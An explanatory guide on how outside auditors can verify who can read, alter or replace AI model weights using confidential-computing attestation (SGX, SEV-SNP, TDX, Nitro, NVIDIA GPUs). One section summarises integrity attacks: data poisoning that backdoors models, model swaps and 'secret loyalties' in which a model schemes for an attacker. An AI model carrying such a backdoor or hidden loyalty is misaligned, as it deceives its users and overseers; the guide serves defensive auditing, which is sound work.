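# Third-Party Verification of Who Can Access AI Model Weights in Confidential Computing

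## What an outside auditor needs to know, and the basic concepts

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that prevent a machine's operating system and administrators from seeing or altering protected software and its data while the software runs. A processor with these features can also sign a report of what it loaded, and anyone who trusts the processor's manufacturer can check the signature remotely. AI developers are interested in the technology as a way to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model without the developer's restrictions or retrain it for other purposes.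 Third-party verification means that someone outside the company checks who has access to the weights, using evidence beyond the company's word.

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that no employee can read a model's weights, and offers as proof a list of staff permissions in which nobody can open the directory where the weights are stored. Even if the list is accurate, it covers only one route to one copy. An administrator of the serving machines can read their memory, which holds the weights unencrypted while the model runs. An engineer who maintains the serving code can add a function that returns the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, gives two examples of code that a reviewer could easily approve. The first returns a single weight by its index, so an engineer can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. The second runs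 the model with a loss function (a measure of error) chosen by the caller. A technician with access to the racks doesn't need an account, and whoever maintains the permissions list can add a name the day after the auditor leaves.

A permissions list would also not show copies of the weights stored elsewhere, or the ways executives could get around access controls. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, said in a talk titled *Security* that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected developers to confine them to data centres. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that executives often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review.

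The developer's claim, read literally, also goes beyond what RAND asks of a company that wants protection against its own insiders. For such a company, RAND wants every interface to the weights to make copying hard, but it still allows 100 people to run arbitrary code against the weights under a tight cap on output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND adds that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) give their users full access to the weights. The auditor therefore has to find out whether a developer that says "no employee" has rebuilt a good part of its research practice or means something narrower, perhaps "no employee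 can read the copies on our serving machines".

It helps to split "who can access the weights" into five questions:

1. Who can read the plaintext weights, that is, the weights in unencrypted form?
2. Who can change the weights?
3. Who can replace the software that handles them?
4. Who can change the key-release policy, the rules under which a machine receives the key that decrypts them?
5. Who can touch the hardware?

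People who have no right to read the weights may still be able to get them indirectly. Someone with the right to install serving software can install software that prints the weights, and someone who can loosen the key-release policy can have the key sent to their own machine. A complete answer to who can read the weights therefore includes everyone who could gain that ability through software, policy or hardware. Often this will be a combination of people acting together rather than one person. RAND, for instance, calls for at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and warns against loopholes such as a "force submit" option or direct access to the files. If that rule holds, no engineer can replace the software alone, but two can if they agree to, and an auditor should record that possibility instead of writing that nobody has access.

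### Theft and tampering

Reading the weights and changing them are different harms. Security engineers use "confidentiality" for secrecy and "integrity" for freedom from tampering. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Banerjee and Aarne address integrity, which they define as the absence of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They also apply the term to the training data and to the infrastructure for training and serving.

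Banerjee and Aarne divide the attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest subversion is a political slant, which evaluators can find by questioning the model repeatedly on political topics. A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. They worry most about what they call secret loyalties, where a model schemes on the attacker's behalf without any trigger. They judged that current models lacked the abilities for this but might soon acquire them.

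Theft and tampering need not involve the same people. An employee who may publish a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but may not read the existing one can substitute a poisoned model without learning anything about the original. Copying the weights, meanwhile, does not alter them. Banerjee and Aarne call substitution a model swap attack, and they think the most promising defence is to sign checkpoints and verify their origin at each stage of development. They are less concerned about cruder edits because weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model's loss jump away from the curve that developers routinely log.

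Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with the training data. Post-training data, the later and mostly private datasets that shape a model's behaviour, is hard to poison without an insider, but pre-training data comes largely from public sources, so an outsider can poison it without any access to the company. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Even if an auditor proved that only three people had write access to the weights, the weights could still contain a backdoor that a stranger planted in a public code repository, and the developer's signature on that checkpoint would still be valid. Evidence about access can help show that nobody swapped or edited the weights after a given date, but checking whether the model was sound on that date requires auditing the data and testing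 the model.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption turns data into a form that is useless without a key. Engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory, during a computation). Protecting data at rest and in transit is ordinary practice, and RAND expects it even of the least secure systems. Protecting data in use is harder, because the processor needs the actual numbers to multiply them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was not mature enough for AI workloads.

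Confidential computing decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators should be unable to read or change. According to RAND's security guide entry *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine usually encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

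A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who keeps the 32-byte hash of a terabyte of weights can later check whether a file is identical to the original. The developer can share the hash without exposing the model, since nobody can work back from it to the weights.

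Large models fill many files, and a Merkle tree condenses all of their hashes into one. Write H for the hash function, ‖ for joining two strings, and hᵢ for the hash of file i. For four files the top of the tree, its root, is

root = H( H(h₁‖h₂) ‖ H(h₃‖h₄) ).

To prove that file 3 belongs to the set, the developer gives the auditor the file, h₄ and H(h₁‖h₂). The auditor hashes the file, uses the two supplied hashes to recompute the root, and compares the result with the root on record. The proof needs about log₂ n hashes for n files, so ten hashes are enough for 1,024 files, and the auditor never has to see the other files. Auditors can use the same construction to check large logs for later alterations.

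A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true, and anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures too. The auditor also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given party, and a certificate chain is a series of certificates in which each key signs the certificate for the next. For a processor, the chain starts from a manufacturer's root key, which the auditor must obtain beforehand by some trustworthy route.

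### Measurements, attestation reports and nonces

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging features are off inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. A TEE may enclose part of one application or a whole virtual machine, which greatly affects how much code an auditor has to examine.

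The signed proof rests on measurements. A measurement is a hash of loaded code, data or configuration, which the hardware records, or software that the hardware has already measured. An attestation report combines measurements with facts about the state of the platform, under a signature whose key the hardware vendor has certified. In its simplest form, the check runs as follows:

1. The auditor picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
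2. The machine places the nonce and its measurements in a report and signs the whole.
3. The auditor follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root key.
4. The auditor confirms that the nonce in the report is the one just sent.
5. The auditor compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that an approved system should produce.

Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record one good report and replay it forever. The nonce proves only that the machine signed the report after the auditor chose the number. The signed values may be much older and may no longer describe the machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example in *RFC 9334* of a machine that saves its values at boot and signs them once a nonce arrives.

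A match with the reference values shows only that the loaded bytes are identical to the approved bytes. The auditor can learn what those bytes do, and whether they could send the weights elsewhere, only from someone who has examined the source code and confirmed that the binary was built from it.

Outside computer security, "attestation" has a looser meaning. RAND's guide entry also uses the word for documents that record the approved use of a model, support its annual review or meet regulatory reporting duties. Such a document is a person's statement, and hardware does not verify it. If a company offers an auditor "attestations", the auditor should ask which kind they are.

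### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force published *RFC 9334* in January 2023 to give remote attestation a common vocabulary. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy, then issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to grant access. *RFC 9334* also defines an endorser, typically the manufacturer, who vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence, and a separate provider of reference values. One organisation may fill several of these roles.

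In one example use of attestation, a manufacturer ships an encrypted machine learning model on devices that its customers own, and wants to keep them from seeing the model's details. The manufacturer's service releases the decryption key if a protected environment on the device passes attestation. In a data centre, the attester is the machine serving the model, and the relying party is the key broker, the service that holds the key and applies the key-release policy.

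An outside auditor can either rely on results from the developer's verifier or run its own, which gives much stronger assurance. An auditor that relies on the developer's results has to trust the developer's policy, its reference values and the soundness of its verifier. An auditor that runs its own verifier depends mainly on the hardware manufacturer, provided that it gets the raw evidence and has an independent source of reference values. Developers have good reason to hesitate before sharing the raw evidence. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it can show an attacker which machines run weak firmware, and that reference values and policies can reveal a system's defences. The auditor will probably have to accept confidentiality terms to get the evidence.

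Even in a flawless report, the manufacturer's endorsement shows that a device is genuine but not who owns it or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given maker. They also observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so owners often prefer to trust only specific machines on their own premises. The scheme depends on the attestation keys and the factory process that installs them, and an attacker who compromises either can forge evidence.

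### RAND's security levels and what they ask of a TEE

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a system could withstand, and gives sample measures for each. The table lists the levels and some of the measures that relate to access.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some measures on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control; a log of which account opened the weights and when |
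| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | Weights on servers only; records that nobody can edit; controls on stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces; caps on the number of people; two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output |
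| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special devices that cannot output the weights |

RAND offers these as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so "we meet SL3" is a developer's own judgement unless somebody has tested it. The place of confidential computing in the table is also a little awkward for an auditor. The table first addresses insiders at SL3, through restricted interfaces, approvals and monitoring, but adds confidential computing, which could keep administrators from accessing the weights, only at SL4. RAND included it there because of an "overwhelming consensus" among its experts, while warning that the GPU version might not be ready for production.

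At SL4, RAND sets three requirements for the TEE. It must protect against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which may output the model's responses but never the weights or the key. SL5 keeps these requirements and, for production systems, adds a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most sensitive keys. The device would store the weights, and its hardware would restrict it to fine-tuning and inference. RAND knew of no existing implementation of such a device.

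The assurances cover much of the five access questions. Physical protection addresses who can touch the hardware. If the key never leaves the TEE, there is no outside policy that someone could loosen, although many designs keep the key with an outside broker instead. The rule on signed code narrows the question of who can replace the software to who holds the signing key and who did the audit. The assurances cover very little about who can change the weights, as expected in a report on theft.

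Current products do not provide the physical assurance. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) reports that commercial threat models for AI accelerators still exclude such attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the CPU for memory isolation and code verification. The phrase "tamper-proof against physical access" in the entry in RAND's security guide reports the view of Vaultody, a company that keeps digital assets for clients, and the entry cites no test. Thiergart and colleagues also find a gap in the rule on signed code, because current products have no mechanism to stop someone from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data.

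The levels have changed little since 2024. RAND's June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added acknowledgments and some material on attack vectors. A follow-up RAND report extends the five-level scheme to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. The 2026 draft comes from a separate non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, and covers only the highest level. It lists integrity and availability as objectives alongside confidentiality, and it allows only tested and signed code near the most sensitive weights. It calls the zones that hold those weights "Weight Enclaves", meaning isolated parts of a network within a single building, not enclaves inside a processor.

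### Who the auditors might be

RAND's benchmarks already include outside review. At SL2, an accredited third party reviews the system and tries to break into it before it is declared secure. At SL3, an elite external team gets the design, the code and a set of employee credentials so that it can simulate an insider attack. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the US intelligence community test AI infrastructure in government-led exercises. The SL5 draft, by contrast, makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority for its facilities, so an outside auditor would be checking an internal sign-off.

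Law and voluntary commitments are now producing further candidates. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An annual auditor can send a nonce on the day of the visit and learn about the machines that respond that day, while an embedded evaluator can send nonces at any hour, without notice, and compare the responses over months.

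Neither position alone entitles an auditor to attestation evidence. The terms of access must specifically grant the rights to choose the nonces, receive raw reports with their certificate chains, obtain reference values from someone other than the team that runs the machines, and see the key-release policy and its change history. Without these rights, an auditor has to rely on the developer's account of its own permissions.

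## Hardware attestation reports from process-based and VM-based designs

How much an auditor can learn from a raw attestation report depends on what the hardware encloses. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) enclose part of a single application. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) enclose a whole virtual machine (VM), which has its own operating system but shares a physical host with other VMs. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, which creates VMs and divides the host's memory and processor time among them, can read everything in every VM. All three technologies keep the hypervisor and its administrators out of the protected memory, but they differ in how much other software shares that memory with the weights and how many other people have access to it.

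### Intel SGX

A programmer who uses SGX splits the application in two. The trusted part, called an enclave, runs in memory that the processor encrypts and that no other code can access, including the operating system. The rest of the application runs normally. *Plinius* (2021), a paper on training neural networks with SGX, describes the function calls that connect the two parts, which are "ecalls" to enter the enclave and "ocalls" to leave it. The enclave cannot open a file or use the network on its own, so it has to pass such requests to the operating system. Each call into or out of the enclave takes time.

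When the enclave starts, the processor records a hash called MRENCLAVE. It covers the initial code and data, according to *Citadel* (2021), a design for training on several parties' private data. *SeSeMI* (2024), an SGX system for serving models, notes that anyone with the same enclave file can compute the expected value independently. The hash does not cover weights that the enclave loads from disk later. To learn which weights the enclave uses, the auditor has to find measured code that checks them, for example by comparing the weight file with a hash built into the enclave.

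An enclave has no operating system or user accounts, so an auditor can concentrate on its code and what that code sends out. But early enclaves were far too small for large models. SGX machines set aside 128 MB for all enclaves together, of which about 93 MB was usable, according to *S3ML* (2020). An enclave that needed more had to swap pages to and from ordinary memory, with integrity checks each time, which made it five times slower on average in a measurement *S3ML* cites. *Privado* (2018) ran image-recognition networks in SGX and traced most of the slowdown in the larger ones to this swapping. Even SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, exceeded the limit when it processed three images at a time. A model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte at one byte per weight, more than 10,000 times the usable space.

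Some researchers got around the limit by giving up on protecting the weights. The 2021 survey *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* describes Occlumency, which loads a model into the enclave piece by piece from ordinary memory, on the assumption that the model is not secret. Another design in the survey, for a TEE common in phones, protects only the last layer of the network. Such designs can protect people's data, but an administrator of the machine can read most or all of the weights.

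The main obstacle to using process-based enclaves is that large models run on GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs works only with a confidential VM. A developer that wants this protection for weights on NVIDIA hardware therefore has to enclose a whole virtual machine. Standard AI software also needs a library operating system, a layer inside the enclave that stands in for the usual one, and *SeSeMI* notes that this adds trusted code for an attacker to target. Memory is no longer the main problem, as *SeSeMI* gives a limit of 512 GB per processor for newer server chips.

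### AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX

AMD puts a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, on the same chip as the main cores. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this processor generates a different encryption key for each confidential VM and installs it in the memory controller, which encrypts the VM's data on its way to memory. The hypervisor never receives the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The hypervisor still decides which physical page of memory each VM address maps to, and someone who controls it could try to swap pages or restore old ones. To catch this, the main cores check memory accesses against a table that records which VM owns each page and at which address.

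The Secure Processor also computes the launch measurement. For each page it loads, it hashes the digest so far together with a description of the new page. Write Dᵢ for the digest after page i and H for the hash function SHA-384. In simplified form,

Dᵢ = H( Dᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pageᵢ) ‖ addressᵢ ‖ typeᵢ ‖ permissionsᵢ ).

The final digest changes if anyone alters a byte, loads the pages in another order or puts the same code at another address. In a typical setup, it covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line, the processor's initial state and the initial ramdisk (a small file system that Linux uses while starting). It does not cover disks that the VM mounts later or code that it downloads.

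Intel gives a similar job to the TDX Module, a program that Intel signs and that runs in a special processor mode. Only this module and the VM itself may read or write the VM's private memory, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). TDX keeps its measurements in five registers, as Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, explain. The register MRTD holds the measurement of the VM's firmware, and nobody can add to it once the VM has been built. The four runtime registers, RTMR 0 to RTMR 3, start at zero, and the VM extends them as it loads more software:

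RTMR ← SHA-384( RTMR ‖ new value ).

RTMR 0 normally holds measurements of the firmware's configuration, RTMR 1 those of the kernel and its boot parameters, and RTMR 2 those of the applications, while RTMR 3 is reserved. An auditor who checks only MRTD verifies the firmware but learns nothing about the operating system, including whether it accepts remote logins.

TDX attestation also depends on SGX. The processor protects each TDX report with a secret key that only it can use, so no other machine can check the report. An SGX enclave supplied by Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the report on the same machine and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote, which outsiders can verify. A flaw in SGX can therefore undermine evidence about a TDX machine.

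Intel has made independent verification easier over time. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) describes Intel's first scheme for SGX, in which a client forwarded the quote to an Intel service that reported whether it was authentic. The newer scheme, which TDX also uses, lets others build their own verification service, though Intel still issues the certificates and revocation lists. Intel has also published the source code of the TDX Module, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the source they reviewed.

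### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro enclave is also a separate VM, but its protection comes from the cloud provider's own system. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer rents a server, called the parent instance, and sets aside part of it, where the Nitro Hypervisor runs the enclave. The enclave has no disk or network connection of its own and communicates only with the parent. The parent's administrators cannot log in to the enclave.

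AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* places the root of trust in the Nitro Hypervisor. The hypervisor produces the attestation document, and Amazon's certificate authority certifies the signing key. The document contains measurements called platform configuration registers (PCRs). According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave has six PCRs, and PCR0 covers the enclave's image file.

AMD and Intel treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker, whereas AWS Nitro relies on the hypervisor to produce the attestation document. If a developer rents servers from AWS, this document can help an auditor rule out access by the developer's own administrators. To rule out access by Amazon's staff, the auditor has to rely on the design of the Nitro system, which the security firm NCC Group has reviewed. If Amazon served one of its own models this way, it would be the developer, the operator and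 the signer of the evidence.

### The main fields of a report

The reports have different layouts, but an auditor looks for much the same information in each.

| Information | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX | Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | MRENCLAVE | MEASUREMENT | MRTD and RTMR 0–3 | PCRs |
| Firmware version | Security version numbers | Four sets of version numbers, including CURRENT_TCB and REPORTED_TCB | Security version numbers for the processor and the TDX Module | No field |
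| Debug setting | Debug flag in the enclave's attributes | DEBUG bit in POLICY | Debug bit in TDATTRIBUTES | No field; a debug enclave has PCRs of all zeros |
| Nonce or public key | 64 bytes of report data | 64 bytes in REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes in REPORTDATA | Separate fields for a nonce, a public key and other data |

The software inside the boundary sets the contents of the 64-byte field. *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in confidential VMs, describes the typical content as a nonce from the attestation service. The software can also insert a hash to commit to a public key or a long document.

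Because a Nitro document has no version field, an auditor cannot use it to tell whether AWS has fixed a known flaw in the hypervisor. AWS also tells verifiers to disable certificate revocation list checks, so they must rely on the certificates' validity dates.

### Administrators inside the boundary

The table below compares the designs by what the auditor has to review and who might still reach the weights.

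| Design | Inside the boundary | Who is excluded | Code to review | Could an administrator inside read the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of one application | Operating system, hypervisor and their administrators | The enclave's code, plus any library operating system | There is no administrator account inside, but the enclave's code could output the weights |
| SEV-SNP | A whole VM | Hypervisor, host operating system, host administrators, other customers | The VM's firmware, kernel, drivers, system services and AI software | Yes |
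| TDX | A whole VM | The same parties as for SEV-SNP | The same software as for SEV-SNP; Intel's TDX Module is also open to review | Yes |
| Nitro Enclaves | A separate VM and Amazon's hypervisor | Administrators of the parent instance; Amazon's staff only if the Nitro design works as claimed | The enclave image, including its kernel | Only if the image contains a login or another way to run commands |

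None of the chip designs fully excludes people with physical access to the hardware. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP users need not trust the hosting company's hypervisor, but must trust the company not to mount invasive physical attacks. Cheng and colleagues find that TDX has no defence against a physical attacker who restores old memory contents. When a report rules out access by "the operator", the auditor should therefore write "the operator's host administrators" and treat technicians separately.

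A confidential VM is practical because the developer can install the usual version of Linux, GPU drivers and AI serving program with few changes. But the Linux kernel can access all of the VM's memory. Anyone with access to root, Linux's unrestricted administrator account, can do the same and can therefore copy the weights.

Suppose a developer builds two VM images that are identical except that one runs a remote login service that accepts the keys of five engineers. Both images produce valid reports on genuine hardware, and the hypervisor cannot read the weights in either VM, but the five engineers can log in to one of them and read the weights there. The auditor can use the measurements to tell which image gives the engineers access, provided that someone has examined the image behind each measurement and listed its accounts. A reviewer should also look for less obvious means of access,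 such as a management program that takes commands from the developer's servers or a service that creates accounts from a central staff directory.

SEV-SNP offers some separation inside a VM through four privilege levels. Software at the highest level can hide its memory even from the kernel. Asad and colleagues describe this as a way to protect small services such as key storage. AI software normally runs under the kernel, so the privilege levels do little to protect weights it has already loaded.

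The usual threat model for confidential AI doesn't quite fit an audit of the developer's own staff. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a company that owns a model sends it in encrypted form to a customer's servers. The design keeps the weights from the host's administrators and from storage, network and data-centre staff, but NVIDIA trusts the model owner to define the VM's software. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious VM image from the model owner or a compromised key-release administrator. Those exclusions are central for an auditor who wants to know whether the developer's employees can read the weights, because the developer built the image and probably runs the key broker too.

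### Extending the boundary to NVIDIA GPUs

A confidential VM's boundary includes only the processor and its encrypted memory, but a GPU needs the weights in plaintext in its own memory. The processor and GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, and the host's administrators may be able to monitor or tamper with this connection. Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA protects it on H100 GPUs. Because NVIDIA publishes few details, they modified the open-source parts of the driver and intercepted its communication with the GPU.

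NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the GPU's reports to NVIDIA's root certificate. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Software inside the confidential VM checks it as follows:

1. It collects the certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
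2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It verifies the signature on the report.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of approved values for this driver and firmware, and compares each record with them.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into a state in which it accepts work.

The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The sender encrypts data and places it in unprotected memory, and the receiver copies it from there and decrypts it. On the GPU, the plaintext goes into a protected region that the host cannot read over PCIe. The GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned the 16 MB range that contains them, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what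 those registers do.

Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the commands the driver sends to the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of these commands but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable, and an attacker on the host could alter some of it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. These findings did not expose weights. However, the weights reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing, and because CUDA is closed source, the researchers could not confirm how it protects them. They saw CUDA fetch suitable encryption keys and inferred that it uses them. An auditor therefore has strong circumstantial evidence that CUDA encrypts the weights, but still has to trust NVIDIA that it does.

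A good GPU report alone is weak evidence of who can read the weights. The confidential VM prepares everything sent to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration, so a root user in the VM can read the weights without attacking the GPU. For this reason, NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the SEV-SNP or TDX measurements together, and the VM receives secrets such as the model's decryption key only after the check succeeds, according to the company's post about its Blackwell GPUs.

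Two valid reports might still come from different servers. In the announcement of a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed as an open problem how to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a device. Within one server, the measured software in the VM can give the auditor some assurance. If reviewers have confirmed that the software sends weights only to a GPU it has checked, over the encrypted session it set up with that GPU, an attacker gains nothing by relaying a valid report from a GPU elsewhere.

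### How many GPUs fit inside one boundary

The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory each, so a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13. NVIDIA's first software for confidential computing on these GPUs allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. A later mode allows several, but it encrypts only PCIe traffic. For performance reasons, it doesn't encrypt data on NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs. Anyone who could tap those links or the switches between them might be able to read parts of the model.

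On paper, NVIDIA's newer hardware has closed this gap. The Blackwell systems HGX B200 and HGX B300 support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA says that its current rack-sized system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform to do so, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine others among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. These descriptions rest on NVIDIA's announcements. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

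One rack may be enough to serve a copy of a very large model, but training a leading model takes many. NVIDIA says it is working with Noetra on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would be about 382 groups of 72 or 3,438 groups of eight. During training, these groups constantly exchange weight updates over a network that lies outside every group's boundary.

The developer therefore has to encrypt the traffic between groups, and the software in each group has to check the others' reports before sharing keys with them. Without that check, an operator could add an unprotected server to the training run, and the others would send it weights. Because one server's report can only support a claim about that server, an auditor who wants to make a claim about the whole run needs reports from every server that took part, and needs to know that the measured software refuses servers without a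 valid report.

### A verification from start to finish

In this example, a developer serves a model from a SEV-SNP confidential VM with eight Blackwell GPUs. The auditor runs its own verifier and wants to answer the five access questions: who can read the weights, change them, replace the software, change the key-release policy, and physically access the hardware.

1. The auditor chooses a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to the server. At this point the auditor knows nothing, and all five questions are open.

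2. The server returns a report of about 1 KB. The VM has put the nonce in the first half of REPORT_DATA and a hash of its connection's public key in the second half. The auditor confirms that the nonce is the right one. This will rule out an old recording if the signature turns out to be valid, but so far anyone could have written these bytes.

3. The auditor checks the certificate chain. A key specific to the chip and its firmware version signed the report, an intermediate AMD key signed that key's certificate, and AMD's root key signed the intermediate certificate. The auditor compares the root with a copy obtained beforehand, then verifies the signature on the report itself. The auditor now knows that a genuine AMD processor produced the report after receiving the nonce, barring a forgery with a stolen key. The certificate also identifies the chip, which helps an auditor count machines.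 Some cloud providers use an alternative AMD key that hides the chip's identity, and then two reports might come from one machine or two. In either case, the location of the chip and the people who can touch it remain unknown.

4. The auditor downloads AMD's revocation list and confirms that AMD has not withdrawn the certificate. This excludes keys that AMD knows to be compromised. It doesn't yet answer any of the access questions.

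5. The auditor compares the firmware version with a minimum. REPORTED_TCB gives the version behind the signing key, which can lag behind the running version in CURRENT_TCB after an update. The operator may also be able to return to an older version that AMD still permits, so the auditor should set its own minimum. Newer reports also list the protections against known attacks that are active. The auditor now knows that the machine has the required fixes, which matters for whether host administrators can break into the VM's memory. Flaws that nobody has reported could still let them in.

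6. The auditor checks that the DEBUG bit is off. If it were on, host administrators could ask the Secure Processor to decrypt the VM's memory, and the rest of the evidence would be worth little. With the bit off, the auditor can conclude that host administrators have no ordinary way to read the weights in this VM. People with accounts inside the VM might still be able to read them.

7. The auditor compares MEASUREMENT with a reference value. A public tool calculates the expected digest from the firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, command line and number of virtual processors, but the result will match only if the auditor can reproduce each component exactly. A match identifies the software that started. If a review of the full image found no logins and no other way to extract the weights, the auditor can now say that the image gives no administrator access to them. The review has to cover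 the main file system too, which the digest protects only if the measured software checks it against a fixed hash. Changes after launch need separate evidence.

Some developers will ask the auditor to accept any image signed with an approved key, because SEV-SNP reports can also identify that key. The auditor then doesn't have to track every new version, but anyone who can use the signing key can replace the software and still pass the check.

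8. The auditor obtains the eight GPU reports, along with their certificates and a fresh nonce for each, and checks them against NVIDIA's approved values. If the VM checks the GPUs itself, the auditor can rely on its result only because step 7 identified the software that did the checking. The auditor now knows that the GPUs are genuine and run approved firmware. Whether they are the GPUs attached to this VM depends on the VM's software, as described above.

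9. The auditor hashes the public key of the current connection and compares the result with the second half of REPORT_DATA. A match shows that the connection ends inside the attested VM. Without this step, an operator could pass the nonce to a well-protected machine, return its report, and handle the auditor's connection on another machine where staff can read everything. The match is less reliable if an attacker broke into the VM before it requested the report, because the attacker could have made it commit to a key of their own.

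By the end, the auditor knows a good deal about who could read the weights through this server's software when it started. Who can change the weights depends on whether the measured software checks the weight file against a known hash before loading it. If it does, someone who swaps the file on disk will only stop the model from loading. The auditor has to examine the key broker, a separate system with its own administrators, to find out who can change the key-release policy. To find out who can touch the hardware, someone has to visit the data centre or examine its access records.

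## Evidence from boot time and evidence from run time

A server that passes these checks may serve the model for weeks without another one. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake for its GPUs as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to later requests. One check at startup may be enough for a key broker deciding whether to release a key. But an auditor who asks weeks later who can read the weights has to work out which of the startup findings still hold and what evidence covers the time since.

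### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware initialises the hardware and loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before handing over control. On an ordinary server, the record goes to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with eight to 24 registers. These are called platform configuration registers (PCRs), as are the registers in a Nitro document. Software can add measurements to the boot registers but cannot erase them without restarting the machine.

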